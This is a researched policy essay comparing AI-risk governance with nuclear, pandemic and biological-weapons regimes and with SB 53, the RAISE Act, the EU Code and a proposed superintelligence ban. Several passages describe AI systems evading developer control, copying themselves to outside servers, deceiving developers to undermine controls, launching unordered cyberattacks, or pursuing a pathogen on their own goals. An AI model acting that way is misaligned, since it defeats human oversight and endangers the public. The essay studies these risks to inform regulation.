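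Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and made further promises but set no operating rules. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

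In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a similar commitment about the use of nuclear weapons. An agreement of this kind governs how military decisions are made, so it addresses one pathway, a war that machines start or escalate without a human choosing it. It would not restrict what AI systems a company could train.

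| Proposal | Closest nuclear rule | What it attaches to | What it treats as the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inspectors | Reactor licences | Projects above a threshold | The technology, unless it passes inspection |
| The MIRI draft | The NPT and safeguards | Training, chips and research | The technology, chiefly because of loss of control |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deterrence | A rival's project | The technology in a rival's hands, controlled or not |
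| The incident channel | Accident notices and hotlines | An event | Pathways that begin with a visible accident or attack |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Controls on who can order a launch | A decision | A single pathway, automated war |

Gradual disempowerment is missing from the last column. If people lose their influence one commercial decision at a time, there may be no incident to report and no single project to sabotage. A ban on more capable systems might slow the process, but existing systems could be enough for it to continue.

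### Objections to the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI, a general-purpose technology, to electricity and the internet, and reject policies modelled on non-proliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread too widely for such policies to work, and they fear that keeping AI in a few hands would create single points of failure. They would put most defences against misuse downstream of the model, where an attacker would try to do harm.

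Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, so the comparison doesn't fail just because AI has many uses. But nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which helps them tell peaceful uses from military ones. Power stations commonly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%. No instrument can make a similar measurement of an AI model. For example, a model that can help a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

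The lack of fissile material also causes a problem for accounting. When someone steals plutonium, the plant has less of it and the MUF goes up, but a thief can steal a trained model by copying its file, which leaves the original in place. Accounts that recorded only how many models a company had would still balance after the theft.

Governments built nuclear weapons, which have no private market, whereas companies build AI because customers pay for it. Governments also want the advantages AI offers. In Shenzhen, the United States, Russia and China declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next day, Trump said of superintelligence, "Whoever wins SI wins", as reported in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). It's hard to imagine the United States and China signing a similar declaration about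 AI while their leaders believe that somebody will win the race.

OpenAI made a similar objection in the essay that proposed the inspectors. Its leaders thought that stopping superintelligence would be difficult because the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling and more groups were trying to build it. They wrote that even "something like a global surveillance regime" might not be enough. This is a reason to doubt that a ban would work, but OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in reaching that conclusion.

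The IAEA has had failures. In response to OpenAI's proposal, Quartz pointed out that North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors, and that the agency's director general had complained in 2019 of budget cuts and the growing accessibility of nuclear technology. A regime can reduce a danger without ending it, so this objection to the proposal is weaker than it seems. It is much more serious for anyone who thinks, like the MIRI researchers, that one failure would kill everybody.

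### Can chips stand in for uranium?

The usual reply to the objection about fissile material is that AI also has a scarce physical ingredient. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a small number of factories. Inspectors can count chips as they count containers of plutonium, and the MIRI draft depends on them doing so.

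Many chips are already in use, and these would be harder to count than new ones. The MIRI researchers don't think voluntary declarations would be enough to find them, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. They propose combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. The task would be large but not absurd, since intelligence agencies already search for hidden nuclear plants.

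Possession is harder to define for chips than for plutonium. Nobody can make a bomb with plutonium that stays in another country, but a company can train a model on chips that it rents abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A rule about chips therefore has to cover access and use as well as location. Advanced chips may not stay scarce either. Trump said that China would make its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

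The biggest difference is that the amount of computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, while a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium now as it did in 1970. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third every year, which would mean a hundredfold drop in a little over four years. Training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take 10²², and the 16 unmonitored chips that now need four years for the job could finish it in about two weeks.

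Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold reduction. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the MIRI researchers consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

They therefore propose restricting research as well as chips, so that the amount stops falling. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work, and would have inspectors interview them and rely on whistleblowers. This is consistent, but much of the objection still stands, because the scarce ingredient would be partly knowledge, which can't be weighed and which a person can carry across a border.

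Controlling chips can limit AI risk as controlling uranium limits nuclear risk, but only for a while and only for some meanings of the risk. If the danger is a future superintelligence that needs an enormous amount of training, controlling chips would delay it, and the delay might be long if research stopped too. If the danger is a terrorist using a model that already exists, a limit on training would come too late, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

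### What the comparison can settle

A significant quantity of plutonium is enough for about one bomb, which could not cause human extinction. According to RAND's analysis, even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Governments still count plutonium, because nuclear rules don't depend on how many people a war would kill. Governments could likewise limit the training of AI systems without first agreeing on whether "extinction" includes permanent disempowerment. A strict AI treaty, if one ever existed, would therefore not be evidence that its members expected everyone to die.

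Controlling AI the way safeguards control nuclear weapons would require agreement on the cause of the risk. Nuclear safeguards work because every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whoever makes it and for whatever purpose. The different meanings of "extinction risk from AI" share no such ingredient. Large-scale training comes closest, but only for people who mean a future superintelligence. People who mean misuse need rules about existing models, or about pathogens and warheads.

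The 2023 statement named nuclear war, but OpenAI and the MIRI researchers took their models from reactor safety and non-proliferation. You can therefore quickly find out what someone means by asking which nuclear rule they would copy. Someone who wants reactor-style licences thinks the technology can be made safe. Someone who wants an NPT for superintelligence thinks that, for now, nobody should have it. Someone who would be satisfied with a hotline must expect the disaster to begin visibly, while people are still in charge and able to use it.

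## The comparison with pandemics and biological weapons

The 2023 statement listed pandemics next to nuclear war and didn't mention biological weapons. A pandemic can have any origin, but a pathogen counts as a biological weapon because of the purpose someone has for it. Governments have separate rules for pandemics, for biological weapons, and for laboratory work that could cause a serious accident. People who compare AI to biological risks could have any of these rules in mind, and each would lead to a different AI policy.

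### Pandemic rules ignore where a disease came from

The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind almost every country. They define a disease as a condition that could significantly harm people, "irrespective of origin or source". A health ministry therefore doesn't have to know whether an outbreak is natural before reporting it. It asks whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours.

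Ignoring the origin saves time. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, but nobody needed the answer to make a vaccine.

The World Health Assembly (2025), the WHO's governing body, adopted a further treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May of that year. It is not yet in force, and countries can't sign it until they agree on an annex covering how they share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and who gets the resulting vaccines and drugs. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, the 2026 Assembly gave negotiators until the 2027 Assembly or an earlier special session to finish the annex. In mid-November they were still aiming for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The WHO says 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

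*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the draft definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which covers any pathogen that could keep spreading among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators have not settled the wording, but the draft definition depends only on what the pathogen could do, not on anyone's intentions.

### The Biological Weapons Convention bans a purpose

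The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons, but the Convention also prohibits developing and keeping them.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the National Academies reprint, bans biological agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden organisms. ("Prophylactic" means intended to prevent disease.) Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test its vaccine, but an army that keeps the same strain to put in bombs breaks the treaty. The amount is evidence of the purpose, because testing a vaccine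 doesn't require tonnes of anthrax. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore describes the ban as "not absolute".

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons by purpose, so it can cover organisms that nobody had yet made and that a list would have missed. Its members have since confirmed that Article I covers artificial organisms as well as natural ones. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen as a weapon, the pathogen would already be illegal.

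Article I also bans weapons and equipment "designed" to use such agents for hostile purposes, and this provision has been more disputed. Switzerland reserved the right to decide which equipment was covered. The United States objected, arguing that the ban applied only to items whose design showed that they could have no other use or were intended for the prohibited use. The ICRC points out that few items would meet this test. Few AI models would meet it either. A model trained only to invent toxins might, but a general-purpose chatbot would not, even if it could provide extensive information about toxins.

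The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, but Article IV requires each of them to prohibit and prevent the activities it bans on their own territory. National laws therefore cover terrorists and companies.

### Nobody inspects the laboratories

The Convention has no body to check whether its members obey it. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025), Lucas Fluegel, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, explains why and calls the Convention "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Countries spent years negotiating a verification system, but the United States refused to support it in 2001. Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the equipment and methods for making a medicine can also make a weapon.

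Each member of the Biological Weapons Convention has so far relied on its own resources to judge whether the others comply, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

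The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the Biological Weapons Convention, defines weapons by their intended use, yet it provides for inspections. It lists the chemicals of most concern, which governments must declare, and since 1997 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has sent inspectors to military and industrial sites. The OPCW spent more than $32 million on verification and inspections in 2022. The entire budget of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2023 was $2.1 million, which paid for meetings and a staff of four.

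Inspections have not ended chemical warfare. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile was gone, but the UN disarmament yearbook for 2022, from UNODA, refers to the repeated use of chemical weapons over the previous decade. Chemicals are also easier to check than organisms, because a stock of nerve agent doesn't grow by itself, while a few living cells may become a large stock within a month. An AI model is more like the cells, since one file can be copied a thousand times.

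Even so, inspections might work without catching anybody. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the threat of a visit can lead a secret programme to stop work, move its equipment or destroy some of its stock. Biological agents are sensitive to such disruption, but a developer could move an AI model to another building and find it exactly as capable as before. AI inspectors would therefore gain less from the threat of a visit than biological inspectors would.

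In September 2025 Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel thought AI could not solve the problem alone but hoped the speech would revive the talks. A working group was already discussing verification by then. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), when the group met in August 2026 it had only five days of negotiation left before it had to report to a review conference in 2027, and its members still disagreed about much of the text.

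### Rules for research that could go wrong

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how the work could resume. They were worried about accidents and left biological warfare off the agenda.

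They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger, but that a few were too dangerous to do for now. The precautions included physical barriers and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US government turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

Laboratories now work at four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy people ill. Level 4 is for some of the most dangerous viruses, such as Ebola, and staff either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets. Scientists who work with Ebola have to take these precautions whatever the purpose of their research.

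Some rules stop research instead of containing it. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries without adequate oversight. Such research could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious in dangerous ways. He also suspended federal funding for it elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy. Research aimed at developing a vaccine is not exempt. But a funding rule doesn't stop a laboratory that pays for its own work.

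Controls also apply to materials. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, and Trump's 2025 executive order called for a revised version. Companies that screen have to consider the customer's purpose, but they check every order, including those placed for good reasons.

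### Three different policies for AI

People who see AI risk as a kind of pandemic risk will want society to be able to withstand a disaster whatever its cause. Power companies would keep manual controls, hospitals would practise working without their computers, and countries would store food. Benthall's argument for public health is an example of this approach. Governments could also copy the four questions from the International Health Regulations. The Chinese and American governments have not defined which incidents their new channel covers, but they could agree to report any AI incident that is both serious and unexpected, or that could spread to computers in other countries. Neither government would first have to establish whether a criminal, a mistake or the AI system itself was responsible.

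Manual controls would also help against gradual disempowerment, since people who can still run a power station have some influence over whoever wants the electricity. However, this approach mostly limits damage after something has gone wrong. That is sensible for disasters that leave people alive to respond, but it is a poor substitute for prevention if one failure could kill everyone.

A law modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention could let anyone use an AI model to study viruses but prohibit using it to make a weapon. This would leave medical research alone and suit someone whose main fear is terrorism. It would share the Convention's main difficulty of telling legitimate work from misuse, since a doctor and a terrorist might ask the same questions about a virus.

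Laboratory rules could serve as a model for limits on developing or running certain AI systems, whatever their makers intend. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. The MIRI researchers' limit on training is closer to the decision at Asilomar to postpone some experiments.

The same pathogen can fall under all these rules or only some of them:

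| What happens | Pandemic rules | Ban by purpose | Rules on activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use an AI system to make a pathogen and release it | Apply once people fall ill | Illegal from the start | Screening might stop the DNA order |
| Vaccine researchers use an AI system, and a virus escapes by accident | Apply once people fall ill | Not broken | Laboratory rules apply from the start |
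| An AI system acting on its own goals has a pathogen made and releases it | Apply once people fall ill | No human had the forbidden purpose | Screening might stop the order, and limits on AI might have prevented the system from existing |

A ban based on purpose works worst for the case in the last row. The company that built the system and its customers wanted to cure diseases, and the technician who prepared the sample thought it was for a vaccine. Only the AI system intended to make a weapon, and it isn't party to any treaty and can't be imprisoned.

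One could reply that the Convention doesn't depend entirely on intentions. Article IV obliges governments to prevent the production of biological weapons on their territory, so a government that discovered an AI system making them would arguably have to stop it, even if no human intended harm. Article I bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, which inspectors could in principle judge without knowing anyone's intentions. An equivalent rule might ban AI systems that have no peaceful use. It could cover Newport's unsupervised hacking agents, which he thinks most customers don't need.

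But a test of peaceful justification would allow the system that most worries people who fear loss of control. A superintelligence would pass easily because it would have more peaceful uses than any machine in history. The danger is what it might do without being asked. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to regulate the building of such systems, as biologists regulate experiments that might produce a dangerous organism by accident.

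Biosafety rules might still transfer poorly to AI. Biologists can usually choose a containment level in advance because they know something about the organism, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An AI system might also look for ways out of its containment, which a virus cannot do. Biologists were able to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. AI has no established equivalent, though a model that could run only on its developer's own machines would come close. The biologists at Asilomar also had an easier job in some ways, because they were a small group, worked mostly at universities and had few commercial products to delay.

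Rules that restrict activities, unlike bans based on purpose, also restrict people who would have done no harm. Limits on training, for example, would delay some medical discoveries along with any superintelligence. People who think AI could be dangerous no matter who controls it may have to accept this drawback, while those who think it is dangerous only when the wrong people control it have no reason to.

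### What the evidence says about AI as a tool

Most research on AI and biological weapons concerns misuse, particularly whether AI could help untrained people make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half of the participants could use the internet but not AI tools, and the other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

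Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

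When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected a much clearer result. They predicted that 27% of the AI users would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the others.

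The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists in two months, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. But the participants were given a stocked laboratory, which a terrorist would have to obtain.

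In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety tests underestimate the danger. Many of these tests assume that biological work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. They think written instructions can convey much more of the work than the tests assume. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to make explosives, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In an earlier preprint of the paper, they also wrote that it might already be too late for better tests to make much difference.

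Their evidence comes from conversations with the models, so it concerns how good the advice is, not whether a beginner could follow it. The Norwegian case is also only partly relevant, because explosives, unlike pathogens, don't have to be kept alive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws the opposite lesson from the Soviet weapons programme. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples for an anthrax weapon, yet needed five years and a visit from the original scientists to produce it. She adds that a beginner can't tell when an AI system's advice is wrong, and that a pathogen still has to be made into a weapon. But the Soviet state wanted production on an industrial scale, which a group trying to start an epidemic with a contagious disease might not need.

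The novice trial gives each side some support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. That fits Brent and McKelvey's view. But the models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, which people can describe in writing, and many beginners failed to get past the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

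If Brent and McKelvey are right, AI could help more people cause a serious outbreak, which is reason enough to screen DNA orders and restrict what models will explain. Such an outbreak would still fall far short of extinction. Poliovirus paralyses roughly one in 200 of the unprotected people it infects and kills 5–10% of those it paralyses, which is at most about one death in 2,000 infections, and there is a vaccine. The virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease. Neither study tested whether AI could help someone create a pathogen far deadlier than any known one, or how such a pathogen would reach the isolated communities that RAND's extinction study identified as the main obstacle. A person also directed the work in both studies, so they provide no evidence about an AI system that pursued a pathogen for its own reasons.

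## Laws and official reports that name specific pathways

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none defines the danger as extinction. People can sign a statement about extinction or estimate its probability without agreeing on what it means, but a law that imposes fines needs terms a court can apply. California and New York set a far lower threshold of harm and list the ways a model might cause it. A bill in the US Congress would instead ban a technology, superintelligence.

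### California's threshold and its list

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn the group's advice about transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers into law.

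SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and explain how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law doesn't stop anyone from building or releasing a model, so the definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines what a company must assess and report on.

The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that meets two conditions. The first is a threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to large financial damage, which the law sets at more than $1 billion in property. All of the harm must come from a single incident. The second condition is that, in the incident, the model does at least one of the following:

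- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets the threshold and also involves one of the pathways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the threshold and the pathways as alternatives, which would make any escape from control a catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit the second pathway, since AI agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. But it killed no one, so it would have needed to do more than $1 billion in damage to reach the threshold.

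The first pathway treats AI as a tool, and the other two treat it as an agent. The California law also takes a position on Benthall's question of how much of the harm to attribute to AI. It excludes information from a model if someone could find substantially the same information elsewhere, such as in a library book, so it covers the danger AI adds rather than every attack in which someone used AI. The other source can't be another foundation model, so a company can't excuse its chatbot because a rival's would have given the same answer.

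### Extinctions that would fall outside the list

An engineered pandemic would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 whether it killed 60 people or everyone. Some other routes to extinction fit the definition less well.

In RAND's scenario of deliberate warming, the third pathway would apply if an AI system that had escaped human control organised the production of the gases. If people organised it with advice from an obedient AI system, probably none of the three pathways would apply, because a gas that harms people only by warming the planet is hardly a chemical weapon. The hazard that RAND considered most clearly able to kill everyone is therefore probably on California's list only when the AI system has escaped human control.

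In Critch and Tsimerman's story of a robot economy, people starve because solar panels have replaced crops, but no single incident kills more than 50 people. Gradual disempowerment may involve no deaths or property damage. An automated war might also fall outside the law, which excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

The vetoed SB 1047 followed its list of harms with a catch-all clause for other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity". The clause would have covered the gases, but a company would have had to guess what else a court might consider comparable.

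SB 53 requires developers to report some events that harm nobody. They must tell the state if a model deceives them to undermine their controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This lets officials hear about a possible loss of control before anyone dies. The rule doesn't extend the law's list of disasters, because the deception must raise the risk of one already listed.

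### New York adopts the same definition

New York's RAISE Act began with a narrower definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. It included only two pathways: weapons of mass destruction and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

The first version also had a stricter test of causation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Hardly anyone claims that extinction is a probable consequence of releasing one model. A 1% chance of extinction would fail that test, but it could easily be a "foreseeable and material risk" in California's sense.

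Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repeals and replaces the original article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The amendment therefore lowered the threshold from 100 people to just over 50 and added evasion of control to the pathways the act names.

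Fifty deaths would be about one 160-millionth of the world's population of eight billion. Even the MIT and Queensland survey used a threshold of a million deaths.

The low threshold means that a regulator in California or New York can establish just the first few steps of a pathway, without having to show, for example, that a virus would reach everyone on Earth. Any extinction through a listed pathway would pass 50 deaths early on.

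But the same threshold applies to a gas attack on a train and to human extinction, and precautions that are adequate for one may be useless against the other. A company could study the train attack thoroughly and give little thought to anything bigger. New York's legislature wrote in its findings that developers should take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, but it did not add a higher threshold with stricter duties, which would have helped enforce that principle.

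### Europe names four risks and leaves room for others

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which requires no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose AI models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Extinction would qualify, but so would many harms that kill nobody. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

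A company could not do much with that definition alone. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, therefore specifies four systemic risks that companies must always assess if they sign up to its safety chapter:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

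The first three closely resemble the American pathways. The Code adds manipulation, which covers part of the slower route that Kasirzadeh described. The Code also covers accidents with dangerous materials, so the pathway could include researchers who mean no harm.

Signatories also have to search for systemic risks from their models that aren't on the list. This is an attractive compromise between a list and a general definition. The four named risks give regulators a minimum to enforce, and a company that discovers a fifth can't ignore it just because the drafters left it out. But the company does the searching, and it has little reason to look hard for a danger that would delay its product. Regulators could penalise a signatory that skipped the search more easily than one that searched half-heartedly and found nothing.

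### Three meanings of "loss of control"

The American and European texts both include loss of control but define it slightly differently. Under the California and New York definitions, a model has to evade the control of its developer or user. The European Code refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has the most demanding definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

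Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and its developer finds the copy and deletes it an hour later. The model has evaded control in the American sense, and the chance of such an event is something to assess under the European Code. It isn't a loss of control under the international report's definition, because the developer regained control. A stolen model that obeyed the thief wouldn't meet that definition either, because someone would still control it even though the developer didn't.

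The report, published in February 2026, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause such a scenario but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The assessment of current systems predates the Hugging Face break-in by several months and does not cover the other pathways. For example, a model too weak to permanently escape human control might still help someone make a pathogen.

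None of the three definitions requires anyone to die. The international report's definition is closest to the philosophers' concept of permanent disempowerment, but humanity would hardly be disempowered if people could not regain control of one AI system running on a few rented computers. Losing control of one AI system is different from humanity losing control of its own future, and a law can test only for the first.

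### An American law that defines existential risk as extinction

One statute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, uses the philosophers' term "existential risk" and defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Congress passed the act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

This is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's use, because a permanent dystopia doesn't count if people survive it. The Act has a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that would significantly harm human civilisation or set it back on a global scale. A collapse would fit that definition, but peaceful disempowerment might not, since civilisation could still be flourishing.

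The Act requires the government to assess five specific threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, along with threats from emerging technologies. It doesn't name AI, but RAND's 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security covers AI as the emerging technology.

Congress could use an untested word like "existential" because the Act imposes duties only on the government, which has to estimate these risks over the next 30 years and plan for them. California and New York needed more exact wording because a developer that ignores their definition can face a penalty.

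### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a bill in Britain had the same aim. Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence between the summary they published on September 3, 2026, and the release that accompanied their bill on September 23, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Under both definitions, a system counts as superintelligence if it passes either of two tests.

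| Test | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Matches or exceeds humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks" | Exceeds humans "across most domains" |
| Power | Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Example of disempowerment | Overthrowing or undermining the US government | Overthrowing the federal government |

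The first intelligence test could have covered chatbots already on sale, since they match people at a broad range of tasks. The second is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The test of power resembles the definition in the MIRI researchers' draft treaty, but their draft mentions only humanity's destruction. Under the bill, overthrowing one government would be enough. A system that helped a general stage a coup in Washington might therefore count as disempowering humanity, even if people in every other country were unaffected.

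Sanders, one of the ban's sponsors, called AI "an existential threat to humanity". Casar, another sponsor, warned that superintelligence could kill "countless numbers of people", whether "the wrong humans" or a rogue AI controlled it. The ban doesn't depend on which description is right, because a prosecutor would need to prove what the system could do, not how many people it might kill.

The bill also needs to define superintelligence because Donald Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The day before the bill was introduced, he told the United Nations that American government documents would use the term too, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A law that banned superintelligence without defining it could then seem to ban ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

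### From one technology to six traits

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the bill also bans systems that might lead to one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the list also includes evading shutdown, unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

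Sanders's bill names a technology but also lists traits, and much of the list matches California's. Because one trait concerns weapons, the bill covers misuse of weaker systems, which the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 does not. California requires companies to assess these dangers, while Sanders's bill would forbid the systems.

The bill would also stop the training and modification of advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version defines these as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the department's head would adjust every year. The EU uses the same threshold to trigger risk assessments instead of a halt.

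People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which HK01 explains as forced dissolution and seizure of their assets.

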